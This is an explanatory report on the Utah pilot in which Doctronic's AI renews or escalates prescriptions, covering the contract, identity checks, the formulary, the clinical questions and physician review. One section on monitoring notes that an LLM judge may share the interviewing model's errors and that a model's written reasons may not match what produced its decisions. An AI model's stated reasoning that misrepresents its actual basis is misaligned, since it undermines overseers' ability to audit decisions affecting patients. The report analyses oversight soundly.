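# How Doctronic's AI Renews or Escalates Prescriptions in Utah's Pilot

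## The Utah pilot and the rules it sets aside

Since December 2025, people in Utah have been able to ask Doctronic's AI system to renew an existing prescription. The health technology company runs the system under a temporary contract with the state. A patient opens Doctronic's web application, verifies their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, the US network that carries electronic prescriptions and supplies patients' medication histories. The AI then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It either recommends the renewal or escalates the request to a licensed human doctor, who decides. As of August 2026, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a doctor had to approve every renewal before it went to the pharmacy, according to Fierce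 Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

Under the contract, the pilot moves in three phases from a doctor checking every renewal beforehand to doctors checking a sample afterwards. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* advertises an AI with authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop". The contract grants that authority, but Doctronic cannot use it until the second phase. In April 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the Office, 2026), which made the agreement and supervises the pilot, told the state's medical board that a licensed physician was still reviewing and approving every renewal.

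### Renewals and missed doses

A renewal is a new authorization for a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed to the patient, at the same dose. The press and the state often call this a "refill", but pharmacists also use that word for the additional supplies included in the original prescription. Once those run out or the prescription expires, the patient needs a renewal. In the pilot, each renewal covers 30, 60 or 90 days, according to the Office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. A first prescription, a new dose or a new frequency must still come from a licensed physician, according to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

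The authority to prescribe normally comes with a professional license. Under the Utah Code's *Unlawful and unprofessional conduct* section, it is unlawful to issue a prescription without that authority or to aid someone who does. Physicians have this authority, and Utah has in recent years extended it to nurse practitioners, physician assistants, psychologists and pharmacists. A pharmacist may also give an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine without the prescriber's authorization, limited to 30 days or the last quantity dispensed, according to the Office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

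Patients often learn at the pharmacy counter that their prescription has expired. The pharmacist then has to contact the prescriber's office, which Doctronic's *Pharmacy Staff Scripts* estimates can take 24 to 72 hours. A patient who has run out misses doses while waiting. The wait can be longer if the office wants to see the patient first, especially where doctors are scarce. All but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county, according to Doctronic's application to the state.

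The extent of the harm this does is much less clear. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder and co-CEO, told Fierce Healthcare that missed medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US and costs the health system $100 billion, and that "friction" in getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. The company uses these figures to argue for its own product, and the totals are national and cover every reason people miss their medicine. Even the 30% is too broad, since Pavelle's examples of friction include being unable to afford the drug, which faster renewal doesn't fix. Expired prescriptions must account for a smaller share, which Pavelle did not estimate.

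The state made part of this case in its news release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce said there that renewals make up roughly 80% of all medication activity, without giving a source, and quoted Doctronic's other co-founder, the physician Adam Oskowitz, on "over $100 billion" in avoidable expenses. The simpler argument holds up without these figures, because some patients run out of medicine while they wait for a signature, and many of those signatures are routine.

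### The company and the two state agencies

Doctronic has offered a free AI chat service since September 2023. Users describe a health problem, anonymously by default, and the AI gives them information about it. They can then pay $39 for a video visit with a licensed physician. In its application to the state, the company reported more than 14 million chats and more than 100 physicians in Utah. It supported the application with a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth encounters, whose authors include Pavelle and Oskowitz. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The study is weak evidence about renewals, because diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from judging whether someone should stay on a medicine.

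Medical Economics (2026) reported that Doctronic charges patients in Utah $4 per renewal, which the company says covers identity verification and the retrieval of medical records. This seems inconsistent with the application, in which Doctronic promised to pay all identity verification costs itself, with no fee for the user. The Office's director can amend the application's terms in writing, so the parties may have agreed on the change.

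Two agencies signed for the state. The Legislature created the Office, part of the Department of Commerce, in 2024 to study AI and to make temporary exceptions for AI products that existing rules would block. The agency that regulates the field must also sign any exception. Here that was Utah's Division of Professional Licensing (the Division), which enforces licensing rules for doctors, pharmacists and other professionals.

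The pilot operates under a regulatory mitigation agreement. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* defines this as a contract that lets a company use an AI technology "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere with that use". The exception is temporary and covers one company. The agreement must state the limits on the product's use, the safeguards, the relief granted, what consumers will be told about the product, and what the company must report. An applicant must also show potential benefits to consumers substantial enough that they may outweigh the risks, which helps explain why Doctronic's application emphasizes the consequences of missed medication.

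The state wants to help patients get their medicine on time, but the Office says it makes such agreements mainly to gather evidence on whether a rule needs updating and what the new version should be. Its director, Zach Boyd, told Fierce Healthcare that the program is for products that lack a "good regulatory pathway" under current law and whose makers would argue that legislators probably never meant to block them. For this pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce promised to track how promptly patients get their renewals and whether they keep taking the medicine, along with safety, patient satisfaction, workflow and costs, and to publish the findings.

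### What Schedule A permits

The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). All three parties signed it, despite the word "draft" in its heading. Schedule A lists the legal relief. Schedule B is Doctronic's application, including its safety procedures, and Schedule C is the formulary, the list of medicines the AI may renew.

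Schedule A permits Doctronic, during the contract's term, to let its AI send Utah-licensed pharmacists the authorization to renew a prescription, provided that the patient lives in Utah and the prescription has been verified. The Division promises not to act against this use as unlawful conduct. The promise covers practicing a licensed profession without a license and issuing a prescription without prescriptive authority. Both remain unlawful under the statute, and the Division would normally pursue them. The promise matters to Doctronic because a person is strictly liable for each violation in the Division's own proceedings, so good intentions would be no defense. The promise lasts only while Doctronic complies with the contract.

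The Utah Code's *Scope of telehealth practice* section lists duties that providers owe patients they treat remotely. Schedule A applies these duties to Doctronic's AI as if it were such a provider, but changes or removes six of them.

| Normal rule for a telehealth provider | Under Schedule A |
|---|---|
| Establish a relationship with the patient, including showing one's license and credentials | Counts as met if the AI follows the patient workflow in Schedule B |
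| Before prescribing, establish a diagnosis and identify underlying conditions and contraindications | Counts as met on the same condition |
| Do not prescribe solely from an online questionnaire, an email or a history the patient has compiled | Counts as obeyed on the same condition |
| Know the medical resources near the patient, including emergency care, so as to refer when needed | Counts as met if the AI follows the escalation procedures in Schedule B |
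| Create and keep medical records and make them available to the patient | Does not apply |
| Hold an active license in good standing | Does not apply |

The second and third rows matter most for safety. A human provider must diagnose the patient and know what would make the drug dangerous for them, but the contract treats Doctronic's AI as having done both once it completes a procedure. Whether the patient is as well protected as before therefore depends on how good the procedure is. The ban on prescribing from a questionnaire alone was an awkward fit for the pilot in any case, since most of what the AI learns about a patient's current health comes from the patient's own answers. The AI also has the photograph and the Surescripts history, and lawyers could dispute whether those make the answers more than a questionnaire, but Schedule A settles that question in advance.

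Several duties still apply. The AI must meet the same standards of practice as a traditional clinic, and Doctronic must be available to the patient for follow-up care. A little surprisingly, given the exemption on medical records, a report must also reach the patient's regular provider within two weeks unless the patient declines.

The Division will also not enforce its own more detailed telehealth rule, as long as the AI meets the duties that remain. That rule, the *Telehealth* section of the Utah Administrative Code, requires providers to verify the patient's identity and location, let the patient choose a pharmacy and, where possible, a provider, and obtain informed consent. Schedule B restores much of this by committing Doctronic to check identity, send the prescription to the patient's chosen pharmacy, and ask for consent.

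Every renewal carries a physician's name, and a doctor named on a prescription written by software could face discipline for it. Another clause in Schedule A protects providers who work for Doctronic from the licensing rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct, but only where they rely on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and have no direct contact with the patient or another provider. A doctor who takes over an escalated case and talks to the patient is not protected. The wording suits the later phases better than the first, in which the doctor does more than serve as the named prescriber by reading the case and approving it.

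### What stays in force

Any rule not listed in Schedule A still applies. The contract expressly preserves the laws on privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure. Before the AI handles a request, Doctronic must tell the patient that they are dealing with generative AI and can complain to the Office. The AI may renew only drugs on the formulary, which contains no controlled substances. The relief does not cover Doctronic's chat service or video visits. It also does not affect an injured patient's right to sue, because the Division has given up only its own enforcement.

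Federal law is also outside the agreement, because Utah can relax only its own rules. Federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, as the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, has signaled that it does not plan to intervene. That signal gives Doctronic less protection than the Division's written promise in the Utah contract.

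### Dates and term

Boyd and Pavelle signed the contract on October 23, 2025, and the Division's director, Mark Steinagel, completed it on October 24. The service went live in December, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. The state announced it on January 6, 2026. Some later documents give that date as the start of the agreement, including the April letter in which the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's suspension.

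The contract runs for 12 months from signing, so the first term left less than eleven months of live service. Either the Office or Doctronic may end it earlier for any reason. Doctronic may request one extension of up to 12 months but must do so at least 30 days before the term ends, which put the deadline in late September 2026. The Legislature has since loosened the general limit, and the Utah Code as amended in 2026 lets the Office grant up to two extensions of an agreement. In its FAQ, the Office gives the pilot's dates as October 2025 to October 2026 and says that any continuation requires a new decision by the Office.

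## Checking the patient, the prescription and the medicine

Before the AI asks about a patient's health, Doctronic must check who the patient is and whether they have a current prescription for a medicine on the formulary. The table lists the checks in order. All except the location check come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Doctronic.

| Check | Input | Test | On failure |
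|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Location of the patient's device | Is the patient in Utah? | No renewal |
| Disclosures and consent | The patient's acknowledgment and agreement | Has the patient given both? | The patient cannot go on |
| Account | Sign-up details | Does the patient have a free Doctronic account? | No renewal |
| Identity | Proof of identity | Is this person who they claim to be? | The request ends with a support email address |
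| Label | Photograph of the bottle or an old label | Can the software read the medicine, dose and prescribing details? | The request ends with a support email address |
| Name | Name on the label and the verified identity | Do they match? | The request ends with a support email address |
| Surescripts | The patient's prescription history | Is there a newer prescription with another dose or schedule? | If there is, the request goes to a provider licensed in Utah |

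### Location, disclosures and consent

The contract lets the AI renew prescriptions for Utah residents but describes no check on where a patient is. According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026), the company uses "multi-layer geolocation" to confirm at every request that the patient is in Utah, and the pharmacy must also be in Utah. Because this checks location rather than residency, it would reject a Utah resident on vacation in Nevada and accept a visitor to Salt Lake City. Doctronic also limits the program to residents, but it does not list an address check among its steps, though an identity document would often show a home address.

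The patient receives the disclosures as soon as they indicate they want a renewal. Besides the AI notice and the complaint route, Doctronic must give its name and contact details and explain exactly how it will use and share the patient's data, including the whole conversation with the AI. The patient must acknowledge all this before using any of the AI's functions. The contract also forbids Doctronic from selling the data or using it for advertising, even with names removed.

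Patients must also consent to take part, and under Schedule B they can ask for a human doctor at any point.

### Proving who the patient is

The contract requires Doctronic to use an identity-checking company that meets IAL2, the second of three "identity assurance levels" in guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The contract names CLEAR and ID.me as the likely candidates. At this level, the company collects evidence such as a driver's license, tests whether it is genuine, and compares its details with a reliable record. It must then confirm that the evidence belongs to the person presenting it, often by comparing a selfie with the license photo. The patient can do all this from home. The third level adds a trained person who attends the check.

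The aim in the contract is to stop one person from opening several accounts and collecting the same medicine through each. Requiring an account would not be enough, since anyone can sign up again with a different email address.

The live service seems to check documents and faces. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reported that it compares a government ID and a selfie with existing records. That is consistent with IAL2 but doesn't establish that the check meets it, and Doctronic's program page doesn't name the standard or the company that performs the check.

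This design is poorly suited to patients who rely on a relative to manage their medicines. Many people who take donepezil or memantine, two dementia drugs on the formulary, are in this position. The relative's identity would not match the name on the bottle, and Schedule B has no procedure for someone acting on a patient's behalf.

### Two failures with different consequences

Under the contract, the patient next photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Image-recognition software reads the medicine, the dose and the prescribing information, and the AI checks that the name on the label matches the verified identity. If any of this fails, the AI tells the patient that Doctronic can't help and gives them an email address for technical support. No doctor automatically sees the request. That is reasonable for a blurred photo, which the patient can presumably retake, but someone who has recently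 changed their name could run out of medicine while dealing with technical support. They would still have the general right to ask for a human doctor, though the contract doesn't explain how that right works after the AI has turned them away.

The Surescripts query comes after the label has passed. Suppose the patient photographs a bottle of 10-milligram lisinopril, a blood pressure medicine, but their doctor raised the dose to 20 milligrams in the spring. The label is genuine and the name matches, but renewing that prescription would return the patient to the old dose. When the query finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the contract requires that the case go to a provider licensed in Utah, and the AI may not choose between the two itself.

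This check depends on how complete the history is. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utahns can use A.I. to renew their drug prescriptions* (2026), Oskowitz said that the shared database connects to about 95% of pharmacies. If a patient filled the newer prescription at a pharmacy that isn't connected, the query could miss it, and the old dose would look current.

A second weakness is that a prescription may still look active in the dispensing data after a doctor has stopped the medicine, even if every pharmacy is connected. In a May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy called the Surescripts record a "fill record" and an EHR a "clinical narrative". An EHR may show that the doctor stopped the medicine at a recent visit, but the contract's test looks for a newer prescription, which a doctor doesn't write when simply stopping a drug. Michelle McOmber, chief executive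 of the Utah Medical Association, raised a related problem with The Salt Lake Tribune, asking how the AI would know that a prescription was only meant as a temporary trial. In both cases, Doctronic has to rely on the patient's answers or on a doctor who knows more than the pharmacy record shows.

The contract also sets no maximum age for the prescription. Schedule B accepts "an old prescription label" and requires only that a licensed provider has prescribed the medicine before. On its public pages, Doctronic asks for an "active" prescription without defining the term, but it also invites patients whose refills have run out.

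### How the live service differs

By January 2026 the prescription check seemed to work the other way round. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes a reporter's test of the service in Salt Lake City. Patients confirmed that they were in Utah and shared selfies and a photo ID, and Doctronic then listed their medications and whether each could be refilled. The reporter chose a normally eligible medicine, was refused, and was connected to a doctor by video chat. The reporter had recently refilled the medicine and declined the new prescription. Axios did not establish whether the recent refill caused the refusal.

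Medical Economics also described a service that retrieves the patient's prescriptions and highlights the eligible ones. According to Doctronic's *Prescription refills without the wait*, patients first select a medication, and the company then verifies the active prescription. *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026), from the pharmacy benefits company Healthesystems, gives a slightly different account, in which patients enter the name of the medicine themselves. Patients can also start at the pharmacy counter by scanning a QR code, according to Doctronic's scripts for pharmacy staff.

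None of these accounts mentions a photo of a label. Doctronic has probably replaced the photo with the list from the patient's prescription history, although it may still ask for one in some cases. The accounts don't mention an amendment to the contract either.

The list is likely an improvement for most patients. It avoids blurred photos and misread labels, and it makes forged labels useless. But a photograph as well as the list could show Doctronic that the patient's bottle didn't match the pharmacy record. Without the photograph, a patient who is still taking an old dose has to mention it during the clinical questions. The identity check also matters more, because someone who passes it under another person's name may see that person's medicines as well as renew them.

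### The fee

Doctronic may have dropped the $4 fee reported in January. Its program page, updated on July 23, 2026, describes renewals as "currently free". The company's undated service page still lists a price of $4, but the two pages share most of their wording, so the service page is probably an older version. Doctronic's landing page for the service also lists the $4 price, with a limit of one refill per request.

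The fee appeared to conflict with Doctronic's application, which promised free checks of identity and the prescription. Dropping the fee would resolve that conflict. While the fee applied, it was also unclear whether patients whose requests failed had to pay, because Healthesystems put payment before Doctronic's review and Doctronic's service page puts it after approval. In every account, the price of the medicine is separate.

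### What is on the formulary

A patient can pass every identity and prescription check and still be refused because the medicine isn't on the formulary. Schedule C of the contract contains 192 numbered entries in nine classes. Some entries are combinations of two or three drugs.

| Class | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inflammation and pain | 50 | Ibuprofen, albuterol, cetirizine, prednisone |
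| Cardiovascular | 42 | Lisinopril, atorvastatin, metoprolol |
| Digestion and nutrition | 32 | Omeprazole, ondansetron, folic acid |
| Mental and brain health | 21 | Sertraline, bupropion, donepezil |
| Women's health | 15 | Contraceptives, estradiol, oxybutynin |
| Metabolic | 12 | Metformin, levothyroxine, alendronate |
| Eye | 8 | Latanoprost, timolol |
| Men's health | 7 | Finasteride, sildenafil, tamsulosin |
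| Blood thinners | 5 | Apixaban, clopidogrel, aspirin |

The published medication totals differ for simple reasons. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum, uses the contract's total of 192. The Salt Lake Tribune gave 191, which matches the number of entries on Doctronic's public list, where only the lidocaine patch is missing. Doctronic introduces that list as "190 medications", but its program page gives "approximately 190", so the most common figure is probably rounded.

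The current total is probably lower. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (July 2026) reported that several medicines had been removed over safety concerns, including one for irregular heartbeats. That must be flecainide, which is the only drug in Schedule C listed for arrhythmia in general and which the Office had proposed removing in its May memorandum. Doctronic's public list still includes flecainide, but the list is undated and may predate the removal.

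Flecainide passed the original vetting. Doctronic's clinical team drew up the list of medicines, and independent pharmacists reviewed it. Several Utah-licensed doctors or pharmacists then examined it with the Division, and Doctronic removed the medicines they considered too risky before the launch. Flecainide came off the list only after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns in public. The Office recommended removing the rest of its drug class "on the same reasoning".

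The blood thinners are still in dispute. Alan Smith, a family physician who heads the medical board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer or another condition that causes internal bleeding. He often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months. A formulary can't account for such changes, because a drug that is safe for a patient now may later become dangerous. The Office kept apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel on the list and proposed stricter screening for them.

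### Are pain drugs excluded?

Several early reports listed pain drugs among the pilot's exclusions. The Fortune article *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* (Nolan, 2026) called them "drugs for pain management", Axios called them "painkillers", and Medical Economics called them "pain medications".

Schedule C contradicts all three. Its largest class, "Inflammation/Pain", includes acetaminophen, the lidocaine patch and nine anti-inflammatory painkillers besides aspirin, among them ibuprofen, celecoxib and ketorolac. The class also covers asthma inhalers and allergy tablets. The pilot excludes opioids because they are controlled substances. The Pain News Network's article *Utah Launches AI-Powered Prescription Refills* correctly described prescription-strength acetaminophen and anti-inflammatories as the strongest pain relievers available in the pilot. By March, Pavelle was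 giving Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) a more accurate list of exclusions: controlled substances, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and injectables.

The error matters because anti-inflammatories can cause stomach bleeding and kidney damage, especially in older patients. Ketorolac is a strange choice for this list because its US labeling limits treatment to five days in total, while the shortest renewal in the pilot is 30 days. The formulary would not block a ketorolac request, but the AI or the reviewing doctor can and should still refuse it.

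Other common descriptions of the list hold up to different degrees:

- **Controlled substances.** The contract bans them, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports "hard stops" in the software against dispensing them. The Office goes further on the same page and rules out "controlled or addictive substances". That is too broad, because Schedule C includes a headache medicine containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming. Federal rules have long exempted that particular combination from control.
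- **ADHD drugs and antibiotics.** Schedule C contains no standard ADHD drug and no antibiotic. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive that he would like the AI to handle prescriptions for conditions such as strep throat in future, which would need a new agreement or an amendment.
- **Injectables.** Insulin and the injected weight-loss drugs are absent. But Schedule C gives almost no strengths or forms, so it doesn't itself separate a tablet from an injection. On Doctronic's public list, the brand names for medroxyprogesterone include Depo-Provera, which is a contraceptive injection. The general exclusion presumably still applies, but a patient reading the list couldn't tell.
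- **Maintenance medicines for chronic conditions.** Most entries fit this description. Benzonatate for coughs and a combination syrup for colds do not, and people usually take ondansetron for short bouts of nausea.

The claim that the list leaves out medicines needing regular blood tests is also doubtful, since it includes levothyroxine.

### How much the AI may renew, and how often

The AI can renew a listed medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't change the treatment, so it can't respond to poorly controlled blood pressure by raising the dose or switching the drug. Schedule C lists one or two diagnoses beside each medicine, but the contract doesn't expressly ban renewing a listed medicine for another condition. Its ban covers only medicines missing from the list.

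The limit on repeat renewals is much vaguer. Schedule B allows only "a limited number" for each medicine before the patient must see a clinician, in person or by video, and leaves the number to the accepted standard of care. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the two state agencies told the medical board that a physician must evaluate patients "at regular intervals", but didn't specify the intervals. This leaves a gap, because a patient could in principle renew every 90 days for a long time, with each request looking like the last.

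In its May memorandum, the Office proposed specific supply limits and visit schedules for some of the riskier drugs. For the three blood thinners, the first supply would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90, with physician reviews twice a year after that. Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would need a visit at day 60 and then every quarter. Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure, would need a visit at day 90. The AI would no longer be able to renew short courses of steroids, because a patient who needs a second course may have a new or worsening problem.

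## The clinical questions and the decision to renew

After Doctronic confirms the patient's identity and medications, the AI asks about their health. On its program page, Doctronic calls this a "brief clinical interview" and says the whole renewal takes a few minutes. But its contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires a "thorough, medication-focused medical history" in eight parts, following the same reasoning as a licensed physician. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a patient with one medicine and no problems could get through the eight parts quickly.

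The Utah Department of Commerce told the medical board in April 2026 that the AI must carry out this assessment in all three phases. The questions should therefore be just as thorough once doctors stop approving each renewal in advance.

### The eight parts of the assessment

The contract lists what the AI must find out, but not the wording of the questions or which answers rule out a renewal. The examples in the last column therefore come from ordinary medical practice, and include only medicines in the contract's formulary.

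| Part | What the AI must find out | An answer that should count against renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Medication | The exact medicine, dose, frequency and route, such as by mouth or inhaled | The label says one metoprolol tablet twice a day, but the patient takes one a day |
| 2. Indication | The condition that the medicine treats | The patient started omeprazole for an ulcer that has since healed |
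| 3. Efficacy | Whether the medicine still works for that condition | A patient with asthma now needs their albuterol inhaler every day instead of once a week |
| 4. Side effects | New side effects or a change in how the patient responds | A patient on atorvastatin has new muscle pain and dark urine |
| 5. Interactions | All other current medicines and supplements | A patient renewing sildenafil also uses nitroglycerin for chest pain |
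| 6. Recent health changes and laboratory tests | Changes in chronic conditions, new medical events, and whether the patient has had the appropriate monitoring tests | A patient on metformin has just learned that they have kidney disease |
| 7. Allergies | Known allergies and any new sensitivities | The patient broke out in hives after taking ibuprofen |
| 8. Symptoms | Symptoms related to the medicine or the condition | A patient taking furosemide for heart failure has gained weight and gets breathless lying down |

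Sildenafil and nitroglycerin together can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure, so a doctor would normally refuse to renew the sildenafil. The patient with asthma probably needs more treatment, and refusing to renew the inhaler would make things worse. The AI can't add a medicine or change a dose, so it should escalate both cases.

The questions about side effects and symptoms overlap, which is probably useful. Lisinopril, for example, often causes a dry cough. A patient who has not linked the cough to the tablets might not report it as a side effect, but might mention it when the AI asks about symptoms.

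Doctronic's program page describes an automated check for drug interactions, allergies and contraindications (conditions that make a drug unsafe for a patient) through First Data Bank, a commercial database of drug information. A database suits this task because it returns the same warning every time for the same pair of drugs, which a language model may not. But the check can miss interactions if the list of medicines it receives is incomplete or wrong.

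The pharmacy history supplies much of that list. Suppose a cardiologist replaced a patient's lisinopril with sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure medicine, and the patient later asks to renew the old lisinopril. Taking the two together can cause life-threatening swelling of the face and throat. Both drugs should appear in the Surescripts history, so the database could flag the pair even if the patient never mentioned the change. Over-the-counter ibuprofen and most supplements won't appear there, so the AI can take them into account only if the patient mentions them.

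The eight parts leave out missed doses, which is surprising because the pilot exists to prevent them. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, lists "adherence patterns" among the things a renewal decision may need to assess. For instance, someone with heart failure who has been off carvedilol for several weeks usually has to restart at a lower dose, so renewing the old dose would be a mistake. The pilot is meant to attract people who have run out of medicine. The AI may still ask about gaps when it confirms how often the patient takes the medicine, and the pharmacy history would show a long gap.

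The most specific public rules concern three blood thinners. In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that the AI ask about the following before every renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel:

- signs of bleeding, such as unusual bruising, black stools, blood in the urine, coughing up blood, or small cuts that keep bleeding
- neurological signs that suggest bleeding in the brain
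- a recent start on aspirin or another anti-inflammatory painkiller
- a recent or planned invasive procedure

A single "yes" would send the case to a doctor. Rules like these for the rest of the formulary would let outside doctors spot a missing question before a patient was harmed. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists "Clarification of process on certain drugs" among the changes to the pilot. That may refer to the blood thinner questions, but the slides give no details.

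### How the AI reaches a decision

After the interview, the AI applies what the contract calls "evidence-based clinical guidelines" and either recommends the renewal or escalates the case. It must escalate if the case falls outside the guidelines, is clinically complex, raises a safety concern, or involves conflicting information.

The contract describes a "multi-agent AI system", meaning that several AI components divide the work. No public document explains how they divide it, though one might conduct the interview while another checks the answers against the pharmacy history. Doctronic says its general health platform uses more than 100 specialized agents, but it doesn't say how many of them handle renewals.

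Neither Doctronic nor the state has published the decision rules or the full set of questions, or named the guidelines. The contract refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" but doesn't specify any. The choice of guideline can change the outcome. For high blood pressure, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association recommend a target below 130/80, while the American Academy of Family Physicians recommends a standard target below 140/90. A patient whose readings average 135/85 meets only the second target, and nobody outside the pilot can tell whether the AI would consider that patient's blood pressure well controlled.

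It is also unclear how much of the decision follows fixed rules. According to the contract, Doctronic trained the system on "established medical protocols", which could mean several things. A fixed rule, such as escalating every patient with a reading above a certain number, gives the same result each time, and a doctor can inspect it. A language model can handle an answer that no rule covers, but it may give different results for two similar patients. Doctronic's system may well combine the two.

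### How AI monitors the AI

Under the contract, a large language model (LLM) must review every patient conversation for quality and safety, a method known as "LLM as a judge." Other monitoring software looks for responses that depart from medical guidelines. If it detects signs of urgent danger, such as a serious drug interaction or a patient whose condition is getting worse, it should bring in a physician immediately.

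A second model reading the conversation could catch some mistakes, such as the first model ignoring a patient's mention of dizziness. But the contract doesn't specify whether this review must finish before the prescription goes out. Once doctors no longer approve renewals in advance, a late review might find an error only after the patient has collected the medicine. The contract also doesn't identify the reviewing model, and one similar to the interviewing model could make the same mistakes. Even a much better model couldn't detect a kidney problem that never came up in the conversation.

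Doctronic must also log every decision point and keep the logs available for review. An investigator should be able to reconstruct from them what the patient said and where the AI decided to renew or escalate. The logs are less reliable for explaining why it did so, because the reasons a language model writes down don't always match what produced its answer. The contract's promise of "full traceability of the clinical reasoning process" is therefore too strong. Each month the Office receives excerpts from a random sample of requests, with identifying details removed.

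The system may also change during the pilot. The contract provides for regular updates to its guidelines and safety settings, and for "feedback loops" that bring clinical outcomes into the AI's training. This seems to conflict with Doctronic's statement on its program page that it never uses patients' data to train AI models. Doctronic may have dropped the plan, or it may not count outcomes as patient data.

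### An invented patient on lisinopril

Ruth, an invented patient, is 58, lives in Ogden and takes 20 milligrams of lisinopril once a day for high blood pressure. She has no refills left and asks for another 90 days. Her identity and prescription have passed the earlier checks.

Ruth tells the AI that she takes one 20-milligram tablet every morning for her blood pressure. Her readings at home average 124/78. She has no cough, dizziness or other side effects. She takes no other medicines or supplements, and the pharmacy history shows none. She hasn't been ill or in the hospital, and she had blood tests at her annual checkup in March. She has no allergies, chest pain, breathlessness or swelling.

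Ruth's answers all support renewal. The medicine is working, she tolerates it well, and nothing she has said suggests she needs a different dose. The AI should recommend the renewal, which in Phase One then goes to a doctor for approval.

Suppose Ruth changes one answer and says her lips swelled twice last month and went back to normal within a day. The AI should escalate, even if her blood pressure is good. The swelling may be angioedema, a rare reaction to lisinopril and related drugs, and another episode could block her airway. A doctor would normally stop the lisinopril and choose a different type of medicine, but the AI can do neither. The case is also urgent because Ruth may still have lisinopril tablets at home.

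In a harder version, Ruth gives the same answers, but her March blood test showed too much potassium, which lisinopril can cause. She hasn't read the clinic's message about it in her online account. She truthfully says that she had the test and feels well. The AI would probably recommend the renewal, because nothing in the interview or the pharmacy history points to a problem.

### What the system can see

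The AI has the patient's own account, the prescription, and pharmacies' dispensing records. Doctronic's formulary page advertises a review against the patient's "full medication history", which would not include blood test results. Clinics and hospitals keep those results, along with doctors' notes, in the patient's electronic health record (EHR). Doctronic's description of the renewal process, updated in July 2026, mentions neither the test results nor the notes.

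The contract includes laboratory tests in the sixth part of the assessment, but the AI must ask only about their "completion". Ruth's answer meets that requirement without revealing the result. A patient could volunteer the result, but the contract has no step for uploading a laboratory report.

Early data from the state suggest that the AI takes laboratory tests into account to some extent. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, a summary by an association of clinical documentation specialists, the AI escalated some cases because the patient needed new laboratory work. But in the 9% of recommended renewals where the reviewing doctor disagreed, the doctor wanted more information, such as confirmatory laboratory results, before renewing.

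Azra Bihorac's article *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) names levothyroxine and sacubitril-valsartan, both on the formulary, as drugs that need blood tests to be used safely.

Levothyroxine replaces the hormone that an underactive thyroid fails to make. Doctors set the dose using a blood test for thyroid-stimulating hormone, usually repeated about once a year in a stable patient. How the patient feels is a poor substitute for the test. Tiredness may mean the dose is too low, or it may have nothing to do with the thyroid. Someone taking slightly too much may feel well but have a higher risk of an irregular heartbeat and bone loss. If that patient tells the AI that they feel fine, their answer is very weak evidence that the dose is right.

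Sacubitril-valsartan can cause harm much faster. The drug can raise potassium and impair the kidneys, so doctors check both with blood tests. High potassium often causes no symptoms until it disturbs the heart's rhythm. Many patients who take sacubitril-valsartan also take spironolactone, another drug on the formulary, which raises potassium further. An interaction check should flag that pair, but cardiologists often prescribe the two together. Whether the combination is safe for a particular patient depends largely on their potassium and kidney results, which the AI can't look up.

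### The missing-data objection

Jaiswal and colleagues base their objection on this gap in *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2026. As Nonalgorithmic reports, they note that public materials don't show that the system can access laboratory results or physicians' notes. They conclude, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

The objection is strong because escalation is meant to make the AI safe. Doctronic claims only that the AI will recognize difficult patients and pass them on, not that it can handle every patient. The AI can do this when the difficulty shows up in the interview or the pharmacy history, as with Ruth's swollen lips, but not when it shows up only in a blood test. Better guidelines or a more capable model would help little, because a patient with high potassium can give the same answers as a healthy one.

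A reviewing doctor may miss it too. According to ACDIS, the doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. A doctor can notice that a test result is missing and ask for it, as some evidently did. But if neither the doctor nor the AI detects a problem, they will agree on the renewal, and the agreement figures will count the case as a success.

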